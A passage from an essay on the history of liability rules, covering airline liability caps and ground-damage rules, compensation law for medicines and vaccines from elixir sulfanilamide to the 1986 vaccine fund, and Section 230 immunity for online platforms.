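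| Montreal, 1999 | $500,000 | about $135,000 |
| Montreal, threshold since December 2024 | $500,000 | about $202,500 |

The last figure is the amount up to which the airline must pay proven losses whether or not it was careless, though people often mistake it for a cap. *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024), from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives it as 151,880 Special Drawing Rights, a unit the International Monetary Fund bases on several currencies. ICAO reviews the amount for inflation every five years. Warsaw had no such review, so inflation reduced the value of the original $8,300 every time governments failed to agree on a change.

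### Why one faded and the other lasted

Callow attributed the decline of strict liability to improved safety. Grigorieff reports that fatal accidents per hundred million passenger-kilometres fell from 28 in 1925–29 to 0.02 in 1999. But Connecticut and Idaho had abandoned the strict rule by 1931, when flying was still nearly as dangerous as when they adopted it. British aircraft also became safer, yet Parliament kept the rule. Safety cannot explain why the cap lasted so long either. An airline that seldom crashes can better afford to pay in full when it does, so improved safety should have ended the cap before it ended strict liability.

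The number of governments that had to agree explains more. An American state could drop strict liability by itself, and a court could refuse to adopt it. Amending the Warsaw Convention took a diplomatic conference and then ratification by each country, and by 2000 there were more than 135 parties, whose airlines differed greatly in size and wealth. The United States also objected to any limit at all, so it kept rejecting higher limits that would have helped its own passengers in the meantime. From 1963, when the Hague limit took effect, travellers between countries that had accepted it could claim twice as much as someone flying from New York, until the airlines' agreement of 1966 gave the New York passenger the higher limit.

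Ease of change cannot fully explain why Britain kept its strict rule, because Parliament could have repealed it in any year since 1920. Perhaps the British industry had less reason to want it repealed. Section 76 also stops landowners from suing for trespass or nuisance merely because an aircraft passes over at a reasonable height, so the industry gets legal protection along with the duty to pay. The American model Act contained a similar exchange, as Parker noted. But American flyers also had a right of passage under federal law and court decisions, so a state could drop strict liability without putting their freedom to fly at risk.

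The need to steady insurance rates is a weaker explanation. Hull's argument that a cap would do this was reasonable in 1934, when nobody had much experience of airline losses. But domestic airlines had no treaty cap, and by 1955 they were flying 19.8 billion passenger-miles a year, about three times the railways' figure. If insurers found unlimited liability hard to price, that evidently did not hold domestic airlines back.

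Industry pressure for the cap is well documented, since the Commerce Department's 1933 letter records who wanted it. There is little evidence of similar pressure over the ground rule. Boeing filed its brief in *Crosby*, but most states had dropped strict liability long before, and Callow's account of the repeals doesn't mention lobbying. The industry may have pressed harder for the cap because every passenger on every flight is a possible claim, while few aeroplanes fall on houses, and *Crosby* itself was about a garage roof. Makers of small aircraft got a different kind of protection in 1994, when Congress set a time limit on suits over older planes.

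### Were the two rules locked in?

Strict liability for ground damage did not last in most American states, and legislatures seem to have found it easy to remove. Neither insurance contracts nor organised beneficiaries stood in the way, since future victims on the ground are the kind of scattered group Olson described.

Britain's rule has lasted even though the danger that prompted it has largely gone. One reason for it is as good as it was in 1920, because a householder still gains nothing from aeroplanes overhead and cannot easily find out why one crashed. No industry has had to defend the rule. It seems to have lasted more because it works and is easy to keep than because of lock-in.

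The cap comes much closer. It lasted about forty years after the conditions that justified it had ended, while domestic airlines without a cap showed that the industry could manage without one. The difficulty of amending a treaty explains only part of this, because the Warsaw Convention let an airline agree to a higher limit by contract, as airlines did in the 1966 agreement. They could have raised or waived the limit at any time, but before 1997 they did so across the industry only when the United States was about to leave the convention.

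The Warsaw limits also lasted because the U.S. Senate turned down every compromise and some foreign governments were content with low limits, since awards at home were low as well. Italy's Constitutional Court struck down the limits, according to an American Bar Association publication, while American courts consistently upheld them.

Aviation suggests that the difficulty of tightening liability, K in the earlier example about a legislature's choices, was much greater than the difficulty of relaxing it, as Olson's theory predicts. But the protective rule was in a treaty and the strict one was in state statutes, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the industry's power and how much from the difficulty of amending a treaty.

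### The pilot and the autopilot

Machines took over much of the work of flying during the same decades. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) studied how the law and the public responded to autopilots and to cruise control in cars. They found that attention stayed on the pilot or driver even as automation took over their work. For this reason they doubt that driverless cars will cause a legal crisis, but they want the law to look harder at designers and engineers.

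Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected after the aircraft lost reliable speed readings, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the plane. They did make an error, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and a confusing cockpit.

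That accident has since become an awkward example for the theory, because the blame did not stay with the pilots, although it took seventeen years and a criminal case to shift it. On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and the manufacturer Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reports. A lower court had acquitted both in 2023. Each company received the maximum fine, €225,000, and Air France said it would appeal, according to Statement's *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash* (2026).

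Blaming a pilot also gives the airline limited protection, because as the pilot's employer it usually has to pay anyway. Under the Montreal Convention, it owes the first part of any loss whoever made the mistake. The aircraft's manufacturer gains most when investigators settle on pilot error, because claimants then have less reason to look for a design defect.

In Britain, the Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) recommends that anyone able to intervene in a flight should continue to count as its remote pilot, even if the aircraft normally flies itself. On a commercial flight, that person would have the legal responsibilities of an airline captain. The Commission is right that this gives a clear line of accountability, but one person watching several automated aircraft on a screen could be the pilot of all of them, which is close to the position Elish warns about. Responsibility would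 shift towards the operator only when no human can intervene.

The Commission would keep the existing rules for compensating victims. It expects strict liability to work for drones and air taxis as it does for other aircraft, so a passenger could claim from the carrier, and a householder from the owner, whether a person or a program was flying. It is less confident about claims against manufacturers, which still depend on negligence and a 1987 consumer protection statute. It has begun a separate review of product liability to decide how these rules should apply to AI.

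## Medicines and vaccines: rules rewritten after disasters

Airlines kept one protective rule for about seventy years, but judges and legislators have repeatedly revised the liability rules for makers of medicines and vaccines, usually after a product had injured people or companies had threatened to stop making it.

### A poisonous elixir

In 1937 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. Patients had safely taken sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a tablet and a powder. That year the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid version by dissolving the drug in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. The liquid killed more than 100 people in 15 states in September and October, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), an article in FDA Consumer, the magazine of the Food and Drug Administration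 (FDA).

The families sued under state law. Massengill never admitted liability but paid more than half a million dollars in claims, according to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*. That is a little under $5,000 for each of the 105 deaths counted in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*.

A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress since 1933. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's history, credits the public outcry with getting it passed, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. The new law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but it did not change who paid for injuries. An early draft would have let consumers sue for damages under federal law, but witnesses told Congress that state law already allowed such suits.

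The Supreme Court cited that history in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), when it held that FDA approval of a drug's label did not bar a claim by a musician who had lost an arm after an injection. Two years later the Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs, who must copy the original label. A patient's right to sue over a poor warning can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name drug or a generic.

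### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as an over-the-counter sedative. Pregnant women took it for insomnia and nausea. It harmed perhaps 10,000 unborn children worldwide, many of whom had shortened or missing limbs, before the company withdrew it in November 1961.

Thalidomide was kept off general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer acting under the 1938 Act, found the evidence of safety too thin and kept asking for more. Congress responded to the near miss in 1962 by requiring makers to prove that a drug worked and to obtain patients' consent to trials, but it again left compensation to the states. By then, state judges were extending strict liability to many kinds of products. When the American Law Institute summarised the new rule in 1965, it made an exception for useful products that nobody can make entirely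 safe, provided that the maker prepares them properly and gives a proper warning. Its main example was the rabies vaccine, which could do serious harm but prevented a dreadful death.

In Germany the families had to prove fault. A criminal trial of Grünenthal's staff ran for more than two years before the court abandoned it in December 1970. By then the company had agreed to pay DM 100 million. Parliament put the money into a public foundation, added a similar sum, and cancelled the children's claims against the company. The company's contribution ran out in 1997, and taxpayers have since paid nearly all of the pensions.

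Parliament set a new rule for future cases in the Medicines Act of 1976. A company must pay for death or serious injury if its medicine, taken as directed, does more harm than medical science considers acceptable. It must pay even if it was careful and nobody could have known of the danger. A patient has no claim over an acceptable side effect, such as hair loss from a cancer drug. The Act also required companies to hold insurance or a bank guarantee, and it capped what they owed, at first at DM 500,000 for one person and DM 200 million for everyone injured by one medicine. DM 200 million would have come to about DM 71,000 each for the 2,800 or so German victims of thalidomide whom the foundation recognised. Patients also had to prove that the medicine had caused their injury, which few could do, and parliament eased that burden in 2002.

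Thalidomide helped persuade European governments that the law on defective products needed reform. The European Commission's first draft, in 1976, made producers liable even for dangers that nobody could have discovered. Industry objected that it could not insure against unknown dangers, and the British government took up the objection. The directive of 1985 made producers of all kinds of goods strictly liable but gave them the development-risk defence, under which a producer escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it supplied the product. Governments could refuse to adopt the defence. Finland and Luxembourg refused it altogether, Spain refused it for food and medicines, and Germany kept its own stricter rule for medicines.

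Courts have interpreted the defence narrowly. The European Court of Justice held in 1997 that it depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what companies in the trade usually knew. In 2001 an English judge refused it to the blood service, which had given patients blood infected with hepatitis C. The service argued that it could not tell which bags carried the virus, but doctors knew that some did, and the judge held that the defence does not cover known dangers.

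The thalidomide families, whose injuries prompted the directive, might have lost their claims under it. Some companies tested drugs on pregnant animals in the 1950s, but thalidomide has little effect on the young of rats, so a careful company might have tested it and found no harm. The directive also ended claims ten years after the producer supplied the product. Its 2024 replacement extends that limit to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

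### DES and the missing manufacturer

Ten years would have been far too short for the victims of diethylstilbestrol (DES). American doctors prescribed it from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage, and many continued after a 1953 trial found that it did not work. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it, and the FDA told doctors to stop giving it to pregnant women.

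About 200 companies had made DES, many using the same formula. Twenty years later, few families knew which company had made the pills the mother took. Tort law normally requires a victim to show which defendant caused the harm, so many of the daughters had no claim, however harmful the drug was.

Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers were in that position in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)*. California's supreme court let the case go ahead and held that each company would pay according to its share of DES sales unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question. According to Casebriefs' *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, for this rule to apply, the claimant must sue companies that together had a substantial percentage of the market.

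Suppose that three companies together had 80 per cent of sales, the other companies have gone out of business, and 100 women have each lost $1 million.

| Maker | Market share | Pays each woman | Pays all 100 women | Harm its pills probably did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $500,000 | $50 million | $50 million |
| B | 25% | $250,000 | $25 million | $25 million |
| C | 5% | $50,000 | $5 million | $5 million |
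| Defunct firms | 20% | 0 | 0 | $20 million |

Each woman receives $800,000. In any single case, at least two of the three companies pay for an injury they did not cause, but over all 100 cases each pays for roughly the harm its own pills did. If A proves that it never sold DES in the town where one woman's mother lived, that woman recovers only $300,000, from B and C.

Market-share liability fits a drug that many firms made identically, but even the DES lawsuits "were not universally successful", according to *Diethylstilbestrol and the Birth of Market-Share Liability*. Missouri, Iowa and Illinois rejected the method. In 1989 New York went further than California by making a company pay according to its share of the national market, even if it could prove that it had not supplied the mother.

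In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), another DES case, California's Supreme Court limited its earlier ruling. It confirmed that companies pay only their own shares, so claimants bear the shares of defunct firms. It also held that makers of prescription drugs are not strictly liable for a drug's design, because the judges feared that companies would otherwise withdraw useful medicines. One of their examples was the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP), whose price had risen from 11 cents a dose in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 went into a reserve for lawsuits.

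### Polio vaccine and liability without fault

Vaccine makers had learned thirty years earlier that being careful might not protect them. On 12 April 1955 five companies released several million doses of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which contained virus killed with formaldehyde. Cutter Laboratories of California had failed to kill all of the virus in its doses. According to *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case* (Offit, 2005), 70,000 people developed mild polio as a result, and some became paralysed. Time's *Cutter in Court* counted eleven deaths.

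Anne Gottsdanker, who lost the use of both legs, and Randy Phipps, whose left arm was badly disabled, sued Cutter through their families. After a 27-day trial, the jurors voted ten to two that the company had not been negligent under the conditions of the time, because they thought the testing methods were more to blame. The judge had also told them about implied warranty, a seller's unspoken promise that a product is fit for its purpose. They called that rule "extremely harsh" but voted eleven to one to apply it, writing in a statement quoted in the appeal, *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories*, that they had "no alternative". They awarded $131,500 to the Gottsdankers and $15,800 to the Phippses. The appeal court upheld the result in July 1960, although the children had never bought anything from Cutter.

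The Cutter jurors seem to have understood the science well enough, although Offit, a doctor, worries that judges and juries lack the scientific knowledge to decide such cases. They considered whether the company had been careless separately from whether its vaccine had caused polio. Under the law, Cutter had to pay solely because the vaccine had caused polio.

Unlike Cutter's vaccine, which injured people because something had gone wrong in the factory, Albert Sabin's later polio vaccine could in rare cases cause polio even when made perfectly, because it contained a weakened live virus. Glynn Davis, a 39-year-old man in Montana, took it at a mass clinic in 1963 and became paralysed. The vaccine's risk to an adult was below one in a million, about the same as his risk of catching polio without it. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), the Ninth Circuit nevertheless held that the maker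 had to ensure that people at such clinics were warned, since no doctor was there to weigh the risk for each of them. In *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), another federal appeals court upheld a $200,000 award for a Texas baby whose parents had received no warning at a county clinic, although the company's experts thought she had caught polio from an outbreak nearby.

Warning patients was easy in principle, but the makers did not run the clinics. They now faced claims over rare injuries they could not prevent and over what clinic staff told patients, which they did not control.

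### Makers threaten to leave

In early 1976 a new strain of swine influenza killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers, who had followed the polio cases, refused to cover the manufacturers, and the manufacturers refused to supply the vaccine uninsured. In August Congress directed all claims to the federal government, which could recover its costs from negligent manufacturers. Lawyers call it channelling when a rule sends all claims for an accident to one party.

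More than 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme in December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The epidemic never came. About 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid out roughly $90 million. Congress had settled the liability rule before any member of the public was injured, because manufacturers refused to sell the vaccine without legal protection.

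Television programmes about children allegedly injured by the DTP vaccine set off the next crisis. According to figures the Supreme Court later gave, families filed nine suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers withdrew, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Low prices also drove companies out of the vaccine business, and economists have since tried to measure how much of the decline in the number of makers was due to lawsuits.

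Many of these plaintiffs probably blamed the wrong cause. Researchers later examined 14 people whose brain damage doctors had attributed to whooping-cough vaccination and found that 11 had a gene mutation linked to severe epilepsy. The lawsuits still threatened the vaccine's supply.

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains how it works. An injured person first files a petition against the government, and one of eight "special masters" decides it. The petitioner need not prove that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official list, the Vaccine Injury Table, and began within the listed time, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the petitioner must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the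 injury. Petitioners can still sue the maker if they reject the result or withdraw after 240 days without a decision.

A tax on each vaccine dose funds the programme, at 75 cents for each disease the dose prevents, so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25. The programme pays for medical costs and lost wages, with no overall cap, according to HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that runs it. It also pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and a fixed $250,000 for a death.

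### How far the shield reaches

The Act bars suits over side effects that were "unavoidable" in a properly made vaccine with proper warnings. Hannah Bruesewitz had seizures soon after a DTP dose in 1992 and was left with lasting disabilities. Officials removed her condition from the Table a month before her parents filed a petition, and the special master then found insufficient proof that the vaccine was responsible. Her parents rejected that judgment and sued the maker, arguing that her injuries were avoidable because it could have sold a safer design.

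In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer by six votes to two. Justice Scalia held that any side effect of a given vaccine design is unavoidable if the maker prepares that design properly, so the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act bars all design-defect claims. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought a side effect is avoidable if the company could have adopted a safer design. She warned that the majority's reading left nobody responsible for making companies improve their vaccines as science advances. Scalia answered that regulators and competition push companies to improve them. Sotomayor's point has some force, because the FDA approves the vaccines that companies submit and does not compare every one with the best possible design.

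Congress went further for emergencies with the 2005 Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, which lets the health secretary declare makers and distributors of vaccines, drugs and devices immune from liability, except for wilful misconduct. The secretary issued the COVID-19 declaration in March 2020, months before any vaccine existed.

Injured people must instead apply to a separate fund, which KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) compares with the 1986 fund. Department staff decide the claims without a judge, claimants cannot appeal to a court, and the fund does not pay lawyers' fees. Someone with a lasting shoulder injury after a flu injection goes to a special master, who may presume that the injection caused it, whereas after a COVID-19 injection the same person must use medical records to convince officials that the vaccine did serious physical harm.

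By 1 June 2026 the emergency fund had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, under 2 per cent, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The 1986 fund has compensated about half of its decided petitions. The rules account for only part of this gap, since many applicants to the emergency fund never supplied the required records and most had no lawyer.

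### The fund in 2026

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) reports that people filed more than 30,000 petitions for compensation from the 1986 fund between 1988 and 1 August 2026. By that date, special masters and judges had found 13,310 eligible and dismissed 13,360, and the fund had paid out $5.67 billion, including lawyers' fees. About 60 per cent of awards come from settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury. Influenza vaccine accounts for more petitions than any other.

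The fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025. In that financial year the tax brought in $131 million against expenses of $314 million, but interest and refunds more than covered the difference. KFF also reports that petitions have multiplied while the law still allows only eight special masters, and that a decision usually takes two to three years. Congress has not raised the $250,000 limits, and inflation has cut their value to about a third of the original, much as it eroded the airlines' cap. A bill to raise the limits, add special masters and move COVID-19 vaccines into the 1986 scheme has not advanced.

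Both critics of vaccines and people who want a better fund are now pressing for change. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, accused the programme of "favoritism, and outright corruption" in 2025 and argues that it should cover more conditions, including autism. KFF found no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism. Some of Kennedy's allies want to add as many as 300 conditions to the Table. The secretary can change the Table by regulation, though opponents could challenge this in court.

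Such a change could affect the fund more than any bill. About 3.6 million American children are born each year, and officials estimate that one in 31, or roughly 116,000, has autism. If a tenth of those with autism received the average award for 2025, about $138,000, awards for each year's births would total $1.6 billion, and the reserve would last around three years. Children who need lifelong care would probably receive much more than the average.

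Changes under way at the department are smaller. In July 2026, CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported a plan for a table of injuries that officials would presume were caused by COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, with a formal proposal due in November. Alvarado's *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (2026) reported that in October the department announced a research clinic, a new monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. More reports could bring more petitions even if the Table stays as it is.

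### Who moved the rules

American judges made most of the changes that favoured victims, from *Gottsdanker* to *Sindell*. Congress made the main changes that favoured vaccine makers, in 1976, 1986 and 2005, each time because it feared for the supply of vaccines. Olson's theory would predict that a few companies with much at stake would do well in Congress, but these companies also had leverage that the railways, with their fixed track, lacked. A company that earns little from a vaccine can stop making it, and if only one or two others remain, children go without. Parents of injured children also campaigned for the 1986 Act, because it offered them compensation without proof of fault, much as workers' compensation had done for employees.

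No early allocation of liability in this sector lasted, so medicines give little support to the idea that the first rule persists. The 1986 shield is a better candidate for lock-in, because it has survived for forty years even though some vaccines have become very profitable. Merck sold more than $8 billion worth of Gardasil, its vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer, in 2024. But the risk of mass litigation, one reason for the shield, remains. Special masters dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in the 2011 and 2012 financial years, mostly over autism, after finding no credible evidence of a link. Without the Act, manufacturers would have had to defend thousands of those cases before juries.

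### Harms that prompted no reform

A history of reforms after disasters leaves out the harms that nobody noticed. Thalidomide and DES stood out because the injuries they caused were otherwise extremely rare. In the 1971 study of DES, seven of the eight young women with the cancer had mothers who had taken the drug, compared with none of the 32 women in the control group. Later studies suggest that DES also raised the mothers' own risk of breast cancer by about 30 per cent. Because breast cancer is so common, researchers needed to follow thousands of women for many years to detect the increase, and it led to no legal change comparable to market-share liability.

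A drug can cause many deaths before the harm is noticed, as two heart drugs did in the 1980s. Doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. When researchers finally ran a placebo-controlled trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Before the trial, each death had looked like a result of the patient's existing heart disease, so families had no reason to suspect the drugs or sue. No legislature rewrote its liability rules afterwards.

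Disasters can also get too much credit for the reforms that follow them. The bill that became the 1938 Act was already four years old when the elixir killed people, and Germany's Medicines Act came fifteen years after thalidomide's withdrawal. These episodes also cannot show how many useful medicines liability has kept from patients, because a company that drops a product without asking Congress for help, or never develops it, prompts no legislation.

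## Online platforms: an immunity enacted at the start

Congress shielded internet companies in February 1996, early in the industry's growth, whereas it had shielded vaccine makers only after lawsuits helped to drive most of them out of the market. Amazon had been selling books online for seven months, and Google, YouTube and Facebook did not exist. Two court rulings about older dial-up services had alarmed legislators because, together, they exposed a company that moderated its message boards to more liability than one that ignored them.

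### Two rulings about message boards

CompuServe sold access to news, databases and discussion forums over telephone lines. One forum carried *Rumorville*, a daily newsletter of broadcasting gossip. An outside firm wrote it and loaded it on to the system without CompuServe reading it first. The owners of a rival newsletter sued CompuServe over statements in *Rumorville*, including one that called their product a scam. Defamation law can hold a publisher, such as a newspaper, responsible for whatever it prints, including readers' letters. A distributor, such as a bookshop, is responsible only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor and ruled in its favour.

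Prodigy, a competitor, advertised itself as a service for families. It issued guidelines, screened messages for offensive words and appointed "board leaders" who could delete posts. In October 1994 an unidentified user wrote on its "Money Talk" board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud in a share offering. Stratton sued for $200 million. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state judge held that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by choosing to edit, although its users posted about 60,000 messages a day and nobody could have read them all. (Stratton's two leaders pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 1999.)

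Neither ruling bound courts elsewhere, and an appeal court might well have rejected the second one, but Congress acted without waiting for an appeal. Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment to undo *Stratton Oakmont*, and the House adopted it in August 1995 by 420 votes to 4. It became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The Supreme Court struck down that Act's main restrictions on indecent material in 1997, but Section 230 survived.

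### What Section 230 bars and leaves open

The central provision states that nobody who provides or uses an "interactive computer service" shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A company that relies on it must show that it runs or uses such a service, that the claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker, and that someone else supplied the content. A newspaper can be liable for printing a libellous letter, but not for the same letter if a reader posts it in the comments on the newspaper's website. A separate provision protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith.

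Section 230 still lets the victim sue whoever wrote the post. In FindLaw's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lists the laws that Congress left untouched as federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law and, since 2018, certain laws against sex trafficking. State laws that are consistent with the section also remain in force.

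Companies also remain liable for content they create. Roommates.com, a site for finding shared housing, made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the site's own questions but did protect it from claims over what users wrote in a blank comments box. A newer dispute is whether Section 230 covers text that an AI system composes.

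In 1996 it was unclear whether an online company became liable for a harmful post once it knew about it. On 25 April 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on the online service AOL for T-shirts with jokes about the dead. It told buyers to call "Ken" and gave the number of Kenneth Zeran in Seattle, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran could not change the number because he ran his business from it. He complained to AOL, but new advertisements appeared, and within days he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. Nobody ever identified the author.

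Zeran argued that AOL was a distributor, like CompuServe in *Cubby*, and knew about the posts because he had told the company. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court in Virginia held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 barred this claim too. The court feared that a service with millions of users could not investigate every complaint and would delete whatever anyone complained about.

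That fear is reasonable. Suppose a site earns a tenth of a cent from a post and receives a complaint about it. If keeping the post carries a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit costing $20,000, it costs the site $200 on average, so the site will delete the post whether or not the complaint is fair. But the court's solution left Zeran with nobody to sue. Courts across the country followed *Zeran*, including California's supreme court in 2006, which admitted that such broad immunity had disturbing implications.

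### Copyright and Europe

In 1998 Congress gave the same companies weaker protection against copyright claims. A site that stores users' files owes no damages for an infringing upload if it did not know about the infringement and removes the file promptly after a valid complaint. The site must also name an agent to receive complaints, close the accounts of repeat offenders, and not profit directly from infringement it could control. If the user objects to a removal, the site restores the file within about two weeks unless the copyright owner has gone to court.

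The European Union chose a similar rule in 2000 for nearly all unlawful content, including libel and listings for counterfeit goods. A host is not liable for unlawful material it does not know about, and it keeps that protection if it removes the material quickly after learning of it. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything they store, though courts can order a host to stop a particular infringement.

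| Rule | No complaint yet | Host ignores a valid complaint | Host screens posts itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cubby*, 1991 | Protected, unless it had reason to know | May be liable | Undecided |
| *Stratton Oakmont*, 1995 | May be liable | May be liable | Becomes a publisher |
| Section 230 after *Zeran* | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| US copyright, 1998 | Protected from damages | May be liable | Protected |
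| EU hosting rule, 2000 | Protected | May be liable | Unclear until 2022, now protected |

A host that loses a conditional shield is not automatically liable, because the claimant still has to win under ordinary law.

These shields have problems of their own. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban and colleagues found nearly 30 per cent of a large sample of copyright complaints questionable. This supports the *Zeran* court's prediction, although copyright owners use automated tools to send millions of complaints, which few victims of libel would do. Lawsuits can also ruin a company that meets every condition. The video site Veoh defeated Universal Music in court but went bankrupt before the appeal ended.

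EU lawmakers have since tightened their rule. A 2019 directive made large video and music platforms seek licences and try to keep infringing uploads off their services. The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept the hosting shield and made clear that a host does not lose it merely by looking for illegal material in good faith, avoiding the problem that *Stratton Oakmont* had created in the United States. The Act also requires platforms with more than 45 million EU users to assess and reduce the risks their services create, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Much of this is regulation rather than liability to victims, though the Act lets users claim compensation for harm caused by a breach.

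### Did the immunity build the industry?

In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), Anupam Chander argues that American judges and legislators rewrote the law in the 1990s to favour internet companies, much as Horwitz says nineteenth-century judges had favoured railways and mills. American companies faced little liability for their users' conduct and few privacy rules. European and Asian companies faced more of both, and Chander thinks this helps to explain why the companies that came to dominate the web were mostly American.

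The argument is strongest for services that consist almost entirely of users' posts. A restaurant review site can draw a complaint from any restaurant that gets a bad review, and it earns very little from any single review. Jeff Kosseff's history of Section 230, *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019), makes the same case about social networks and user-written encyclopedias.

But the comparison with Europe can't separate liability from America's other advantages, such as its venture capital, its universities and a huge market with one language. Copyright is a better test, because American companies had only conditional immunity there. YouTube became the largest video site in the world even though the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion in 2007, in a case settled in 2014. YouTube could afford the lawsuit because Google had bought it the year before. Veoh, a rival video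 site, had no such owner to pay for its copyright litigation. Conditional immunity would probably have allowed a large internet industry, perhaps with fewer small companies.

Critics say that the reasons for full immunity have expired. *The Internet Will Not Break* (Citron and Wittes, 2017) proposed protecting only companies that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses of their services. Platforms can now afford thousands of moderators, software can recognise a good deal of unlawful material, and sites select and promote posts in ways that CompuServe never did. The argument that the industry is young has certainly expired, as it did for airlines. But the *Zeran* court's worry still applies, because without immunity a company with billions of posts would have as much reason as AOL had to delete first and investigate later, as would small sites, which have less money.

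### Why Congress has changed so little

Republicans and Democrats both want to change Section 230, but for opposite reasons. Republicans mostly complain that platforms delete too much, especially conservative opinion, and Democrats that they leave up too much harassment and falsehood. Making platforms liable for what they leave up would increase deletions, while making them liable for what they delete would reduce them. Donald Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 partly because it did not change Section 230, and Congress overrode him. Joe Biden had also called for repealing Section 230 that year. In 2024 the Republican chair of a House committee and its senior Democrat proposed to end Section 230 after 31 December 2025, to force a negotiation, but it remained in force after that date.

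Congress has agreed on narrow exceptions to the immunity. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Boston dismissed a suit by young women whom traffickers had advertised on the classified site Backpage when they were minors. The women alleged that Backpage had designed its posting system to help traffickers avoid detection, but the court held that Section 230 protected those design choices. Two years later the Senate voted 97 to 2 for an act that let trafficking victims sue websites under an existing federal law, allowed state prosecutions, and made it a federal crime to run a site with the intent to promote prostitution.

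Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote. Federal agents had already seized Backpage under older laws before the president signed the act. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new crime once and that no victim had won damages under it. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled that victims must show the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking. The exception therefore led some lawful forums to close quickly but brought victims little money, much as the *Zeran* judges would have expected. Sex workers complained that they had lost safer ways of finding and checking clients.

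In 2025 Congress passed a law requiring platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the requirement, but victims did not get a new right to sue platforms that fail to comply.

### Suing over the design

Lawyers meanwhile looked for claims that would not treat the company as a publisher. In an early attempt, Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr for selling a defective product without adequate safeguards. His former boyfriend had set up false profiles of him on the app, and more than a thousand men had come to his home and workplace expecting sex. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of his suit because the harm came from profiles that another user had written.

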